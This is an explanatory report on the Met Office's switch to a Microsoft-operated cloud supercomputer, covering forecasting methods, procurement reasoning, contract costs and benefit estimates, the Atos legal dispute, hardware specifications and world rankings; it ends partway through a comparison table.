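# The Met Office's cloud supercomputing service

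## What did the Met Office announce in November 2026?

In November 2026 the Met Office, the United Kingdom's national weather service, announced that it had completed a move to supercomputers that Microsoft owns, houses and operates. Until 2025 it had almost always run its supercomputers on its own premises. The Met Office, which dates from 1854, needs very large computers to forecast the weather, warn the public of storms and floods, and study the climate. Airlines, the armed forces, shipping companies and the operators of critical infrastructure rely on its forecasts, and it is one of the world's leading centres of climate research.

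The Met Office (2026) announced that it had delivered "the world's first fully managed cloud supercomputing service for weather and climate science", and that the service was in operational use. This claim is narrower than the announcement's headline, "Met Office completes world-first cloud supercomputing transformation". Many weather services have supercomputers, and the Met Office claims only to be the first to use one through a fully managed cloud service. Whether this is true depends on what other countries' weather services were doing at the time.

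The Met Office had made this claim before November. Its history of computer forecasting, *Numerical Weather Prediction at 60*, calls the 2025 switch to Microsoft's machine a "world first" because the service is fully managed, the same reason given in November. The Met Office's *Our supercomputer for weather and climate forecasting* describes the system slightly differently, as the first cloud-based supercomputer dedicated to weather and climate science.

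The word "completes" is the new part of the announcement, but it is hard to say what it refers to. The Met Office's summary calls the event "another major milestone" without naming the final piece of work. The word cannot refer to the switch of live forecasting, which happened eighteen months earlier, or to the end of the Microsoft contract, which runs for ten years and includes a second generation of machine.

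### Who does what

Cloud computing means renting computers in a provider's data centres and using them over a network. In a public cloud, many customers share the hardware and rent it on demand, by the hour or even the second, while in a dedicated cloud the provider reserves particular hardware for one customer. The Met Office's supercomputer is dedicated hardware within Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

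A managed service goes further than renting a machine because the supplier also houses it, powers it and keeps it running. The customer pays for the resulting capability. In HPCwire's *Behind the Met Office's Procurement of a Billion-Dollar Microsoft System* (2021), a Met Office specialist explained that Microsoft provides the supercomputer, its electricity, its hosting and the support that the Met Office needs to use it. Under the older approach, which the Met Office's *A year of cloud-powered weather forecasting* calls "build and handover", the customer ends up in charge of a very complicated machine.

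The Met Office still gathers the observations, develops the forecasting programs and is responsible for the forecasts, but a private company now runs the supercomputer used to produce them. ITPro's *Met Office hails huge efficiency gains in first year of cloud supercomputing* describes the Met Office as a trading fund within the UK government, which means a public body that covers much of its costs by charging for its services.

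### From funding to completion

The programme took almost seven years to get from the government's money to the November announcement.

- **17 February 2020.** The government confirmed funding of up to £1.2 billion. According to the Met Office's *Up to £1.2billion for weather and climate supercomputer* (2020), the plan at that point was for the Met Office to manage the new machine itself.
- **22 April 2021.** The Met Office announced its agreement with Microsoft. In the Met Office's *Supercomputing leap in weather and climate forecasting*, the start date was summer 2022.
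- **May 2025.** Live forecasting switched to the new supercomputer, nearly three years after that first target. The Met Office had run the old and new machines side by side for more than a month beforehand.
- **10 August 2026.** A new version of MASS, the Met Office's long-term archive of forecast and research data, went into service on Azure. The notice to researchers was the NCAS's *New MASS archive now available* (2026); NCAS is the National Centre for Atmospheric Science, which supports university scientists who use the Met Office's models.
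- **November 2026.** The Met Office announced that the transformation was complete.

### How a forecast is made

The Met Office uses the supercomputer each day mainly for numerical weather prediction, which starts from observations and solves the equations of atmospheric motion step by step on a grid. The Met Office issued its first operational forecast of this kind on 2 November 1965.

The work begins with measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons, ships, buoys, aircraft and radar. *Data assimilation for numerical weather prediction* (Thomas, 2025), a set of slides by a Met Office scientist, puts the total at about 385 million observations a day. Other Met Office figures range from half a million to more than 50 billion, presumably because different things were counted. Satellites supply 90 to 95 per cent of the observations that go into the global forecast, but Thomas credits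 the rest with about a fifth of the total effect on forecasts.

The Met Office does not use most of the raw data in its forecast. Satellite readings in particular can be so close together that several fall within one grid square, and neighbouring readings tend to share the same errors, which the software does not always account for. There is also not enough time to process everything. The Met Office therefore thins the data, and this and other quality checks have removed more than 90 per cent of some kinds of observation.

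Even the full set would leave large gaps, such as over oceans and high in the atmosphere. The Met Office fills them using its previous forecast. It takes what the last run predicted for the present moment, called the background, and corrects it with the new observations. This process is called data assimilation, and its product, the analysis, is the starting state for the next forecast. The Met Office explains that the background and the observations are each weighted according to their uncertainty.

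For a single temperature at a single place, the textbook version of the sum is short:

analysis = background + w × (observation − background), where w = B / (B + R)

Here B is the variance (the typical error, squared) of the background, and R is the variance of the observation. Suppose the last forecast gave 10°C with a typical error of one degree, and a thermometer reads 12°C with a typical error of half a degree. Then B is 1, R is 0.25 and w is 0.8, so the analysis is 11.6°C, much nearer to the thermometer reading. The operational system has to do something like this for the whole atmosphere at once, using readings from different times and quantities that affect one another. For example, an observed fall in pressure also changes the analysed wind. The global model does this every six hours and the UK model every hour.

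The analysis gives values such as wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid. The global model that Thomas describes has approximately 350 million points, spaced about 10 km apart horizontally and stacked in 70 levels up to an altitude of 80 km. The UK model has about 70 million points, also in 70 levels, but they are only 1.5 km apart over the UK itself. It takes the weather at its edges from the global model. A model cannot directly represent anything smaller than its grid spacing, such as an individual shower in the global model, so the program has to estimate the overall effect with simplified formulas.

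The computer then calculates how the values at each point will change over the next few minutes, given the values at the points around it. It uses this new state of the atmosphere to calculate the next one, and so on. The Met Office's *Using a computer model to make a forecast* gives the length of a step only as "a few minutes". If each step were five minutes, a seven-day forecast would take 2,016 steps. Updating 350 million points at every step would take about 700 billion updates in total.

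One such run is not enough, because the atmosphere is chaotic and a small error in the starting state can grow within days into a completely different forecast. The starting state always has errors, so the Met Office also runs an ensemble, which is many runs of one forecast from slightly different starting points or model settings. If 15 of 18 runs bring heavy rain to Devon on Thursday, forecasters can be fairly confident of a wet day. If six do, they still need to tell people about the risk, which a single run could easily have missed.

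The UK ensemble has 18 members, but they do not all run at once. According to the Met Office's *Numerical weather prediction models*, three new ones start each hour, and the ensemble combines them with those from the previous five hours. This spreads the computing over six hours, but means that some runs started from older observations. Mylne (2025) explains that the forecasts on the Met Office's website and app use this ensemble as their only input between 12 hours and four and a half days ahead.

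### Why it has to be fast

A weather forecast loses its value quickly. Even an accurate forecast of the wind at an airport at nine o'clock is no use at ten, and a flood warning has to come early enough to evacuate people or put up barriers.

Thomas's slides from June 2025 give a rough idea of how tight the timetable is. For a global forecast that starts from the state of the atmosphere at noon, the Met Office waits until 2.20 pm for observations and leaves out any that arrive later. Checking the observations takes five or six minutes, the two main stages of assimilation take about 22, and the seven-day forecast takes 58. Run one after the other, these steps take just under an hour and a half, so the full forecast would be ready at about 3.45 pm. Thomas does not specify whether the timings come from the old supercomputer or the new one. On a machine a third as fast, the same forecast would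 finish after 6.30 pm, when the 6 pm cycle would already have begun.

The UK model has even less room for delay. Its cut-off for observations is 45 minutes, and a new forecast starts every hour. Each day, sixteen forecasts cover the next 12 hours, six cover 54 hours and two cover five days. A 12-hour forecast released three hours late would have lost a quarter of its range, and newer runs should have replaced it by then.

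An ordinary computer could solve the same equations, but far too slowly. The first experimental computer forecast in the UK, in 1952, used a grid of 12 by 8 points set 260 km apart and moved forward an hour at a time. It still took four hours of computing, according to the Met Office's *History of numerical weather prediction*. Halving the horizontal spacing of a grid increases the work about eightfold, because there are four times as many points and the time step normally has to be halved as well to keep the calculation stable.

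Supercomputers get their speed by dividing up the work. A computer's central processing unit, or CPU, carries out a program's instructions, and a modern CPU contains many cores that can each work through their own instructions. In a forecast, each core or group of cores handles a patch of the grid. After every step, the cores exchange the values along the edges of their patches because wind and rain move from one patch to another, and a single slow patch holds up the rest. The connections between the processors therefore matter nearly as much as the processors themselves. The seven-day forecast in Thomas's slides ran on 414 of the separate computers, called nodes, that make up a supercomputer.

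The Met Office's current system has around 1.8 million cores and can perform about 60 quadrillion calculations a second, according to Erin Chapple of Microsoft, whom the Met Office quotes in its account of the first year. That is 60 petaflops, or roughly 33 billion calculations a second per core. Such figures usually describe the theoretical peak, which real programs don't reach because processors spend part of their time waiting for data.

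The system relies on CPUs, whereas most of the large computers now being built for artificial intelligence rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images in games. GPUs have many simpler cores that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. This makes them very fast at some calculations but poorly suited to others, and programs written for CPUs usually need substantial changes to run well on them.

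### How climate simulation differs

The Met Office's climate scientists use the same supercomputer as its forecasters, and largely the same software. The Unified Model, which the Met Office introduced in 1990, is a single program for both weather forecasts and climate simulations. A forecast of whether it will rain in Leeds on Friday depends heavily on an accurate starting state, whereas a projection of how often heavy rain will fall there in the 2070s depends much more on greenhouse gases, the oceans and the ice than on the weather on the day the simulation began.

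Simulating a century at five minutes a step takes about 10.5 million steps, compared with 2,016 for the seven-day forecast. At the speed in Thomas's slides, running the global weather model for a simulated century would occupy those 414 nodes for about seven months without a break. Climate scientists usually use a coarser grid for this reason, but they also want several runs of each simulation, and long projects still take months.

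Climate projects don't have an hourly deadline. A long simulation can save its state at intervals and resume from the last save after a breakdown, so a day's outage delays the project by about a day. The same outage during a winter storm would leave forecasters working from the previous day's predictions.

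## Why did the Met Office buy a service instead of a machine, and at what cost?

Before the Microsoft contract, the Met Office bought a new supercomputer about every five years, kept it in its own data centres in Exeter and disposed of it once it was obsolete. Penny Endersby, its chief executive, told Microsoft she thought the new system was the Met Office's 14th generation of supercomputer.

The last machines under the old arrangement were three Cray XC40s. According to HPCwire, each ran at three to seven petaflops on Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a very large set of equations. Two mainly produced forecasts, so that one could take over if the other failed, and the third was for research. At least 80 to 90 per cent of their capacity was in use, which left little room for more detailed models. In 2020 the Met Office expected the Crays to reach the end of their life in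 late 2022.

Richard Lawrence, the Met Office's IT fellow for supercomputing, explained the change of approach at an industry conference in May 2021. The Met Office took about two years on average to buy a supercomputer and another year to bring it into operation. If it replaced its machine every five years, its staff would spend three of those years working on the replacement. Lawrence called this expensive and poor value, and wanted the Met Office to spend more of its time using supercomputers. He said it does no research into supercomputers for their own sake and doesn't consider itself a high-performance computing centre. Endersby also described running them as "now a job for specialists".

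The Met Office's commercial staff and their lawyers gave further reasons in an article for the trade magazine *Partnerships Bulletin* (Jarvis, 2021). They said that buyers who wanted an efficient supercomputer now had to consider cooling, power and how everything fits together, as well as the processor. The team therefore treated the purchase as a public-private partnership, in which a company provides and runs something for years and the public body pays to use it. They considered putting part of the system abroad, where clean electricity was easier to find. But the Met Office serves defence and aviation, so only research work could realistically have gone overseas.

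A service is also more flexible, according to Charles Ewen, the Met Office's technology director. He said on its own news pages that the Met Office can add capacity in Azure for a particular research project without building anything. This is plausible, but the main contract sets a fixed price for a fixed outcome, so extra capacity presumably costs extra.

All of these people worked on the deal or for one of the parties to it, and their main argument, that the new approach saves time, is still unproven. Simon Thompson, the Met Office's chair, wrote in its annual report (Met Office, 2025) that scientists began using the new machine in December 2024, after six years of work on procurement, delivery and implementation. At Lawrence's average of three years per machine, the Met Office could have bought two supercomputers the old way in that time. Supplier delays and a lawsuit took up some of the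 six years and need not happen again, but the new approach will save time only if Microsoft can replace the first machine with the planned second one without another long procurement.

The Met Office had settled on a service before it chose Microsoft. In its February 2020 funding announcement, it still said it would manage the machine itself, but in its tender notice of the same day it asked for "a fully integrated service from 2022 through to 2032" (reproduced by the procurement data company Tussell, 2020).

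### What the business case compared

*Met Office Supercomputing 2020+ Programme* is the fullest public account of the business case. It is an accounting officer assessment by the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which oversaw the Met Office until 2023. In such an assessment, the senior official who answers to Parliament for a department's spending checks that a project is lawful, feasible and good value. Sarah Munby, the top civil servant at BEIS, approved it in September 2022, almost 17 months after the Met Office signed the contract. It is a useful summary of the government's reasoning, but it came too late to influence the decision, and BEIS was assessing its own project.

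The assessment refers to five options at the outline stage and describes four:

- a like-for-like replacement of the Crays, lasting five years;
- a ten-year programme with six times the Crays' capacity in the first half, and three times as much again in the second;
- a ten-year programme with the same first step and a fourfold second step;
- a ten-year programme with the same first step and an eightfold second step.

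BEIS chose the ten-year programme with the threefold second step. It gives a value-for-money ratio of 7.69:1 for this option and 3.67:1 for the like-for-like replacement, which appears to mean £7.69 and £3.67 of benefit for each pound spent. It gives no ratios for the two larger programmes, so it is unclear whether they would have been even better value. BEIS said it stopped at threefold because this was the least capacity that would meet its goals and the Met Office's, and because it kept the investment at a level suppliers were likely to compete for.

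These options differ in how long they last and how much computing they provide, but none of the descriptions mentions who would own or run the machine. The ratios therefore support buying a lot more computing over a longer period, and they would be much the same if the Met Office had bought two large machines and put them in Exeter. Alison Wilson of the Met Office's commercial team told Jarvis that "we could demonstrate value for money" to the officials who had to approve the new approach, but the published assessment does not compare owning with renting. The public case for a service therefore depends mostly on the reasons that Lawrence and his colleagues gave.

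### The price and the risks

The official award notice, the Met Office's *Supercomputing 2020+* (2021), puts the value of the contract at £1,033,729,728 before VAT. Microsoft and the Met Office entered into it on 9 April 2021. The contract provides for new technology after five years and allows the Met Office to extend the ten-year term by up to two years if it gets funding and approvals. The Met Office judged the bids 60 per cent on quality, 30 per cent on total cost and 10 per cent on legal terms.

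The price covers the two generations of supercomputer, data centres, cooling, networking, security, storage and round-the-clock support. BEIS set aside another £192 million for related work over the ten years, such as more UK weather observations and bigger systems to handle the extra forecast data. BEIS also mentions £12 million of "optimism bias", the allowance the Treasury expects departments to make for their tendency to underestimate costs. With the price of the service, these come to about £1.24 billion, which the government usually rounds to £1.2 billion.

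In February 2020 the Met Office expected the contract to be worth £854 million. The final figure was £180 million (21 per cent) higher, and neither the award notice nor BEIS's assessment explains why. An £854 million contract would have left up to £346 million for related work. The total budget hardly changed, so Microsoft's larger contract left much less.

BEIS calls the contract "a fixed price, fixed outcome agreement" and writes that Microsoft has fully accepted the risk of general changes in the economy. Microsoft provides the electricity as well as the computers, so this should mean that it bears the cost if energy prices rise. The Met Office pays on what the lawyers call an availability basis, so payment depends on the service being available. The Met Office defined the outcome using its own forecasting programs. Lawrence explained that bidders had to show a sixfold increase in the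 volume of forecasts it could produce, rather than a number of petaflops.

There is some evidence that this arrangement protects the taxpayer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over the Met Office from BEIS, reported that the programme spent £47.5 million in the year to March 2024 against a planned £100.9 million. Microsoft was running late, so the payments tied to its milestones moved into later years.

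But the contract can't move every risk to Microsoft. The government still loses if better forecasts arrive late or are less useful than it hoped. That same year, DSIT cut its estimate of the programme's benefits from £17.87 billion to £16.80 billion, mainly because of the delays. The fall of £1.07 billion is slightly more than the price of the entire Microsoft contract. Withholding payments saves far less than that, although the savings stay in the government's budget, while the lost benefits would have gone to airlines, households and others across the economy.

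A fixed price over ten years can also be a bad deal for the buyer if computing prices fall faster than expected. Jeremy Brittenden of Hogan Lovells, the law firm that advised the Met Office, told Jarvis that one of the hardest parts was making sure a complete replacement halfway through would be good value when the technology was changing so quickly. According to Lawrence, the contract lets the Met Office compare the new machine with what the market offers at that point and check that it is worth the money. How much this protects the Met Office depends on what it can do if it is not satisfied, which Lawrence did not explain, and by then it will have relied on one supplier for years.

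Microsoft also promised more than £45 million of "social value" over the ten years, for training in the UK and reducing carbon emissions. BEIS counts this separately from the benefits of better forecasts. Microsoft tells the Met Office each year where it will apply the commitments, and the Met Office monitors them.

### How large is the return?

In February 2020 the government department BEIS estimated that the country would get up to £19 of benefit for every pound spent, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Office gets a decade of funding to update supercomputers*. By 2022 its estimate was £9 for every pound, with a "net present social value" of £13.74 billion. This is all the benefits to society minus all the costs, with amounts in later years counting for less than amounts today.

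Economists estimate such benefits by asking what people do differently because of a forecast. An airline that knows the winds can choose a route that burns less fuel. A council that expects a flood can put up barriers, and the benefit is the damage they prevent. Where there is no obvious saving, as when somebody decides whether to take an umbrella, economists can survey people about how much they would pay for the forecast. BEIS reports that government and industry experts helped to develop the models for the supercomputer programme.

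Valuing a new supercomputer takes a further step, because the Met Office already had one and already made good forecasts. Suppose floods would do £1 billion of damage a year without any warnings, and warnings prevent 8 per cent of it. If a faster computer improves the forecasts enough to raise this to 9 per cent, the computer's contribution is £10 million a year. The benefit depends almost entirely on that extra percentage point, which nobody could observe in 2021. The economists had to predict how much the additional computing would improve the forecasts, and then how much people would change their behaviour as a result.

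The published figures are also difficult to reconcile. A benefit-to-cost ratio of 9:1 and a net benefit of £13.74 billion imply costs of about £1.72 billion, nearly half a billion more than the programme's £1.24 billion budget. With costs of £1.24 billion, the benefits would be £14.98 billion and the ratio about 12:1. Discounting the costs of later years would make the mismatch larger.

The 25 per cent allowance for optimism that BEIS mentions alongside the £13.74 billion could explain the mismatch. Reducing £14.98 billion by a quarter and dividing by £1.24 billion gives almost exactly 9:1. BEIS may have applied the allowance to the ratio but not to the £13.74 billion, though its wording suggests that the £13.74 billion already includes it. DSIT's later estimates of £17.87 billion and £16.80 billion don't match either. They are probably totals before subtracting costs, and DSIT doesn't state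 whether it discounted them. Dividing the lower estimate by the programme's cost gives about 13.5:1.

Whatever the explanation, all of these estimates are many times larger than the cost. Even if DSIT's 2024 figure were ten times too high, the benefits would still exceed what the government is spending. However, the 9:1 ratio compares the programme with doing nothing, which would have left the UK's weather service with three worn-out Crays. Almost any working replacement would look excellent next to that. It would be more useful to know how much the chosen programme adds compared with a cheaper, like-for-like replacement, but BEIS published only the two ratios, not the costs and benefits needed to work this out.

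In September 2024 the consultancy London Economics estimated that the Met Office as a whole would deliver £56 billion of benefits over the next decade, or £18.80 for each pound of public money, according to the Met Office's page on its economic research. This estimate is close to the 2020 figure of "up to £19", but it can't be used to check that figure because it covers all of the Met Office's work, including climate science and warnings of solar storms. London Economics also published it eight months before live forecasting moved to the new machine.

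There also seems to be no published measurement of the benefits so far. BEIS made the Met Office responsible for tracking them and reporting every quarter through the government's system for overseeing major projects. In the annual report for the year to March 2025, Thompson still used the future tense, writing that the new facility "will provide billions of pounds of socio-economic benefits". The report came out in July 2025, about two months after the machine took over live forecasting, so there would have been little to measure. DSIT's reduction of £1.07 billion was also a revision to a prediction.

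### The dispute with Atos

Microsoft won against little competition. The award notice lists three tenders, but only Microsoft and Atos, a French IT company, submitted final ones. The Met Office rejected the Atos bid for failing to meet its requirements, and Atos sued in February 2021.

The best account of the argument is by the judge, Eyre (2022), in *Atos Services UK Limited v The Secretary of State*. The Met Office had asked for a main supercomputer, two test systems and a smaller development system, on which programmers could adapt the forecasting software before running it on the main one. The tender documents required these smaller systems to be "architecturally equivalent" to the main supercomputer.

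Atos proposed Intel processors from different generations, Ice Lake and Sapphire Rapids, for the development system and the first main system. The Met Office decided that the processors were not equivalent. It gave Atos zero out of five in three categories, which made the whole bid non-compliant.

Equivalence matters in practice because programmers use a development system to find out how a program will behave before it goes live. If the main machine has different processors or memory, a program carefully tuned on the small system may run at a different speed on the large one, and programmers will have to redo some of the work. One question Atos wanted to put to experts refers to a requirement that programs take the same time and use the same resources on both systems. The requirement is understandable, given the tight forecasting timetable.

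Atos complained that the Met Office had not clearly stated what it required. Both sides agreed that "architecturally equivalent" has no standard technical meaning, so its meaning had to come from the tender documents. The documents followed the phrase with more detailed requirements, and the parties disagreed about whether these defined equivalence or were additional to it. Atos argued that the Met Office had made obvious errors in its marking or had relied on requirements it had never disclosed. It also argued that rejecting the bid was disproportionate when the Met Office could have asked for clarification.

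Atos thought it should have won because it "offered better value for the public purse", according to DCD, a news site about data centres. ITPro's *“Botched government procurement” leads to £24 million Atos settlement* quotes Atos's claim that Microsoft's tender was more expensive, scored lower on quality and left more commercial risk with the Met Office. The government replied that Microsoft's bid was the best value, and that it could not accept a bid that scored zero on some answers, even if it had scored higher elsewhere.

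If Atos was right about the scores, the Met Office paid more for a lower-rated system because of a disagreement over a small part of the order. The decision could still have been right, because a public body that waives a stated requirement for one bidder is unfair to the others. But the scores are not public, and Atos had an interest in describing them as it did.

The lawsuit held up the contract only briefly. The court lifted an injunction in spring 2021, so the Met Office could go ahead while the case continued. Eyre's judgment of January 2022 dealt only with expert evidence. Atos wanted experts to answer 17 questions, and Eyre allowed seven, mostly about technical terms and how the two processors differed. Eyre refused the questions about whether the systems were equivalent, because that was for the court to decide. At trial, the judge would have considered only whether the Met Office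 had made a clear and important error or run an unfair process, and would not have re-scored the bids.

The trial, due to start on 9 May 2022, never took place because the parties settled. The government announced the settlement in June, saying that no party had admitted liability, and BEIS disclosed the amount in its annual report in October. According to DCD, Atos received £24 million: £20.7 million from BEIS and £3.3 million from the Met Office. The government called the settlement the best outcome for taxpayers and said an independent review had found that the Met Office followed its procurement processes. The Labour Party, then in opposition, called the procurement botched.

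The evidence does not fully support either description. A defendant may pay to settle a case that it expects to win, especially when losing would be very expensive, and £24 million is about 2.3 per cent of the contract's value. It is still a large sum to pay a company whose bid supposedly failed a clear requirement. BEIS's assessment of September 2022 mentions that a legal challenge had ended in June, but it does not mention the payment or include it in the breakdown of the programme's costs. Including it would raise the total from about £1.24 billion to £1.26 billion.

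### The latest official figures

DSIT's figures for March 2024 put the programme's whole-life cost at £1,242 million, the same as a year earlier, and its end date in July 2032. Outside reviewers had rated the programme's prospects Green in February, with four recommendations, but the official in charge kept the rating at Amber, the middle of three grades.

The programme was still rated Amber when it left the government's list of major projects in April 2026, according to a summary of DSIT's budget documents by the website Beyond the Vote (2026). The new supercomputer had taken over the forecasts almost a year earlier. NISTA (2026), the government body that oversees major projects, uses Amber to mean that success looks feasible but significant issues need managers' attention. The rating covers the whole programme, so the second machine, which Microsoft has yet to deliver, may be part of the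 reason for the Amber rating.

NISTA cut the list from 189 projects to about 80 that month to concentrate on the most important ones, so the programme's removal does not mean it had finished. Departments became responsible for monitoring the projects that were removed. For the Met Office's supercomputer, leaving the list also ended the quarterly reports through which BEIS had said the benefits would be tracked. NISTA says it wants every project to have a review on leaving that considers how to keep tracking its benefits.

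BEIS allocated £349.1 million to the programme for the three years from 2022 to 2025, according to a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament. For later years, the available totals cover the Met Office's whole capital budget, which includes other investment. DSIT put this budget at £392.9 million for 2025–26 in its February budget update (DSIT, 2026) and at £344.9 million for 2026–27 in May (DSIT, 2026), citing planned supercomputer spending as one reason for the change. The £1,242 million from March 2024 therefore remains the best official figure for the programme itself.

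## What is the supercomputer made of, and how powerful is it?

The Met Office's supercomputer consists of four Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) Cray EX machines in two data centres in southern England. The exact locations are not public, according to Highfield's Science Museum article, *Rain in Five Minutes*. Selwood and Catlow (2025), in *From LEO to Azure*, a set of slides on the Met Office's computers since the 1950s, describe the layout as "4 systems in 2 centres", presumably two in each, and give resilience as its advantage. HPE bought Cray in 2019, so the new machines come from the same line as the three old Crays in Exeter.

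Gayle Sheppard of Microsoft said in 2021 that the machines would use AMD's third-generation EPYC CPUs and that Microsoft would add newer EPYC CPUs later. Together, the machines would have more than 1.5 million cores and a peak of more than 60 petaflops. Microsoft and the Met Office now give figures of about 1.8 million cores and about 60 petaflops, or 15 petaflops per machine if all four are the same size.

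The old Crays had 460,672 cores, according to *Met Office HPC* (Lawrence, 2021). The Met Office put their speed at more than 14 petaflops, or about 30 billion operations a second per core. Each new core performs about 33 billion, so by these figures it is only about 10 per cent faster. Nearly all the extra power comes from having almost four times as many cores, so a program has to spread its work over more of them to benefit.

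Oddly, the number of cores has risen by a fifth since 2021, but the quoted peak has stayed the same. Derecho, an American climate research machine with third-generation EPYC processors, has a peak of about 39 billion operations per second per core, according to the June 2026 ranking of the world's 500 fastest known supercomputers (TOP500, 2026). At that rate, 1.5 million cores would reach 59 petaflops, close to the original specification, but 1.8 million would reach 71. Either Microsoft used a slower version of the processor, or it still quotes the 2021 figure for a system that has since grown.

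ITPro's *Microsoft to help Met Office build world's most advanced climate forecasting supercomputer* mentions that the HPE Cray EX is liquid-cooled. Liquid carries heat away from tightly packed processors much better than air does. Less is public about the new machines' memory and storage. Lawrence reports that the old Crays had 1.6 petabytes of memory and 27 petabytes of disk (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Sheppard gives neither figure for the new machines, only the planned size of the separate long-term archive.

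The service also includes more ordinary cloud computers, Azure's HB-series, which have EPYC processors and a fast network called InfiniBand. *Met Office HPC and Cloud Convergence* (Lawrence, 2021) describes them as the part of the system for work that mostly involves reading and writing data. An example would be calculating the chance of rain in each place from the output of all 18 members of an ensemble. The Met Office used to buy a separate cluster for such jobs.

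### How the processors share a forecast

The global model's 350 million points form about five million columns, each 70 levels high. The program keeps these columns whole when it divides the grid into patches for the cores, which is convenient because rain and sunlight pass down through all the levels.

The seven-day forecast in Thomas's slides ran on 414 nodes. If each node has 128 cores and each core processes a separate patch, there would be about 53,000 patches of roughly 94 columns each, or about 10 columns by 10. With columns 10 km apart, each patch would cover an area about the size of Devon and Cornwall combined.

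Each core needs values from just outside its patch to update the columns along the edge, so neighbouring cores send each other copies of their edge columns at every step. The ring of copied columns around a patch is called a halo. A one-column-deep halo around a 10-by-10 patch contains 44 columns, so the core must receive data on 44 columns to update 100.

This limits how far extra processors can speed up a single forecast. With four times as many cores, each patch would shrink to 5 columns by 5. Each core would do a quarter as much calculation, but its halo would still contain 24 columns, more than half as many as before. If still more cores were added, they would eventually spend most of their time waiting for data. Using extra cores to run other forecasts at the same time, such as more members of an ensemble, is often more efficient.

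The network also has to be consistently fast, because no step of the forecast can finish until the last message arrives. If the seven-day forecast takes 58 minutes and each step covers five minutes of weather, the computer has about 1.7 seconds per step for all the calculations and exchanges. If 50,000 cores each waited for one message per step, and only one message in 100,000 was badly delayed, delays would hold up about four steps in ten, even though the average message time could still look excellent.

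The network inside the four machines is almost certainly HPE's Slingshot. Sheppard does not name it, but every HPE Cray EX between 101st and 200th place on the June TOP500 list uses Slingshot. In slides for a workshop at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Carpenter explains that when too much data heads for the same part of the network, Slingshot identifies the sources of the congestion and slows them down, while other traffic gets through.

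Carpenter also reports a test in which the Met Office's Unified Model ran alongside a program that measures how networks cope with congestion. The test compared a Cray XC40, the same type of machine as the Met Office's old ones, with an 800-node HPE Cray EX. Congestion was "quite apparent" on the XC40. The slides promote Slingshot, and the EX had second-generation EPYC processors instead of the third-generation ones that Microsoft specified. But congestion is a realistic problem for the Met Office, which often runs many programs at once.

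### Is it four times or six times as fast as the old one?

Published accounts differ on how much faster the new system is. Digital Watch's *Met Office and Microsoft debut AI-ready forecasting system* describes it as "more than four times faster than its predecessor". Highfield calls it around six times more powerful than a 14-petaflop predecessor, which would put it at about 84 petaflops, far more than the official 60.

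The two figures measure different things. Theoretical peak rose by a factor of 4.3, from 14 petaflops to 60, while the contract required a sixfold increase in the volume of forecasts. In his slides on cloud convergence, Lawrence lists "6x for Generation 1, further 3x for Generation 2", which would make the second machine 18 times as capable as the Crays. Highfield seems to have combined the contract's multiple with the old system's petaflops.

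Peak speed is a poor measure of how fast a supercomputer can run weather forecasts. Weather programs do relatively little arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory, so the cores are waiting for data much of the time. The TOP500 ranking doesn't reflect this problem because its test, Linpack, does a lot of arithmetic on each number.

The HPCG benchmark resembles many scientific programs more closely than Linpack does. In one HPCG ranking, the American machine El Capitan came first and Japan's Fugaku second. El Capitan was four times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 9 per cent faster on HPCG. On HPCG, El Capitan reached 0.6 per cent of its theoretical peak speed and Fugaku reached 3 per cent, so comparing their peak speeds would greatly overstate the difference in their HPCG performance.

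The Met Office could therefore get six times the forecasts from 4.3 times the peak performance if each petaflop yielded about 40 per cent more useful work than before. Faster memory, a better network and improvements to the software could all contribute, but there seems to be no public breakdown. If the true peak is nearer 71 petaflops, the increase needed is about 18 per cent.

The sixfold figure is more relevant to forecasters because it reflects work they want done. With six times the capacity, the Met Office could in principle run six times as many ensemble members or use a finer grid. Halving the grid spacing takes about eight times the computing, so a sixfold increase would allow the global model to go from 10 km to about 5.5 km. In practice, the Met Office has to share the capacity among several models and its climate research, so no single model is likely to get the whole increase.

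The Met Office could meet the target of six times the volume by running more forecasts side by side, each at a similar speed, so individual forecasts may not finish six times faster. The figure is also a requirement set before Microsoft built the system. The Met Office presumably tested the machines before accepting them, but there seem to be no published results.

### Where does it rank?

In 2021 the Met Office expected its supercomputer to be among the top 25 in the world and twice as powerful as any other in the UK. According to ITPro, Charles Ewen, the Met Office's chief data and information officer, told reporters in 2026 that it was one of the top five CPU clusters in the world. The Met Office's machines don't seem to be on the current TOP500 list, so these claims can't come directly from it.

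Operators enter the TOP500 list voluntarily by running Linpack and submitting the result. Derecho's score is 83 per cent of its peak, and the score of Levante, a German climate machine with the same processors, is 73 per cent. A Met Office machine with a peak of 15 petaflops would therefore probably score between 11 and 12.5 petaflops. That would have ranked it between about 164th and 174th in June 2026, but no Met Office machine is listed near those places. The November list should not be very different, since TOP500 (2026) reports that only 27 of its systems are new, the fewest ever.

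Adding all four machines together gives a much higher figure of around 44 to 50 petaflops on Linpack. According to TOP500 (2026), China's Sunway TaihuLight ranked 27th in June with 93 petaflops and the CPU section of Spain's MareNostrum 5 ranked 61st with 40, so the combined system would have ranked between them. Even if it ran Linpack at its full 60-petaflop peak, it would not be in the top 25. The 2021 claim may have been reasonable for a machine due in 2022, but Microsoft delivered it almost three years late.

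Ewen's claim is better founded, because most of the fastest machines now get their speed from GPUs. However, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the fastest, a Chinese machine, uses only CPUs and reaches 2,198 petaflops on Linpack. Fugaku, another CPU machine, reaches 442. TaihuLight is third among CPU machines, and the Met Office's combined system would be about fourth, just ahead of MareNostrum 5. There could also be large machines that nobody has entered in the TOP500, particularly in China.

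But this holds only if the four machines count as one. Individually, each would rank behind more than a dozen CPU machines that were between 101st and 163rd in June, as well as any in the top 100. The four can't normally work together on one forecast, because the cores need to exchange data many times a second and the machines are split evenly between two data centres. The total is still meaningful for the Met Office because it has many separate forecasts and climate simulations to run, but the relevant figure for the largest single forecast it can make is 15 petaflops.

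The same distinction matters when comparing the Met Office with other weather services. Several of them have pairs of identical machines on the June list, shown here with the Met Office's official total.

| Weather service | Machines | Peak of each (petaflops) | Combined peak (petaflops) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UK Met Office | 4 | about 15 | about 60 |
| Korea Meteorological Administration | 2 | 25.5 | 51.0 |
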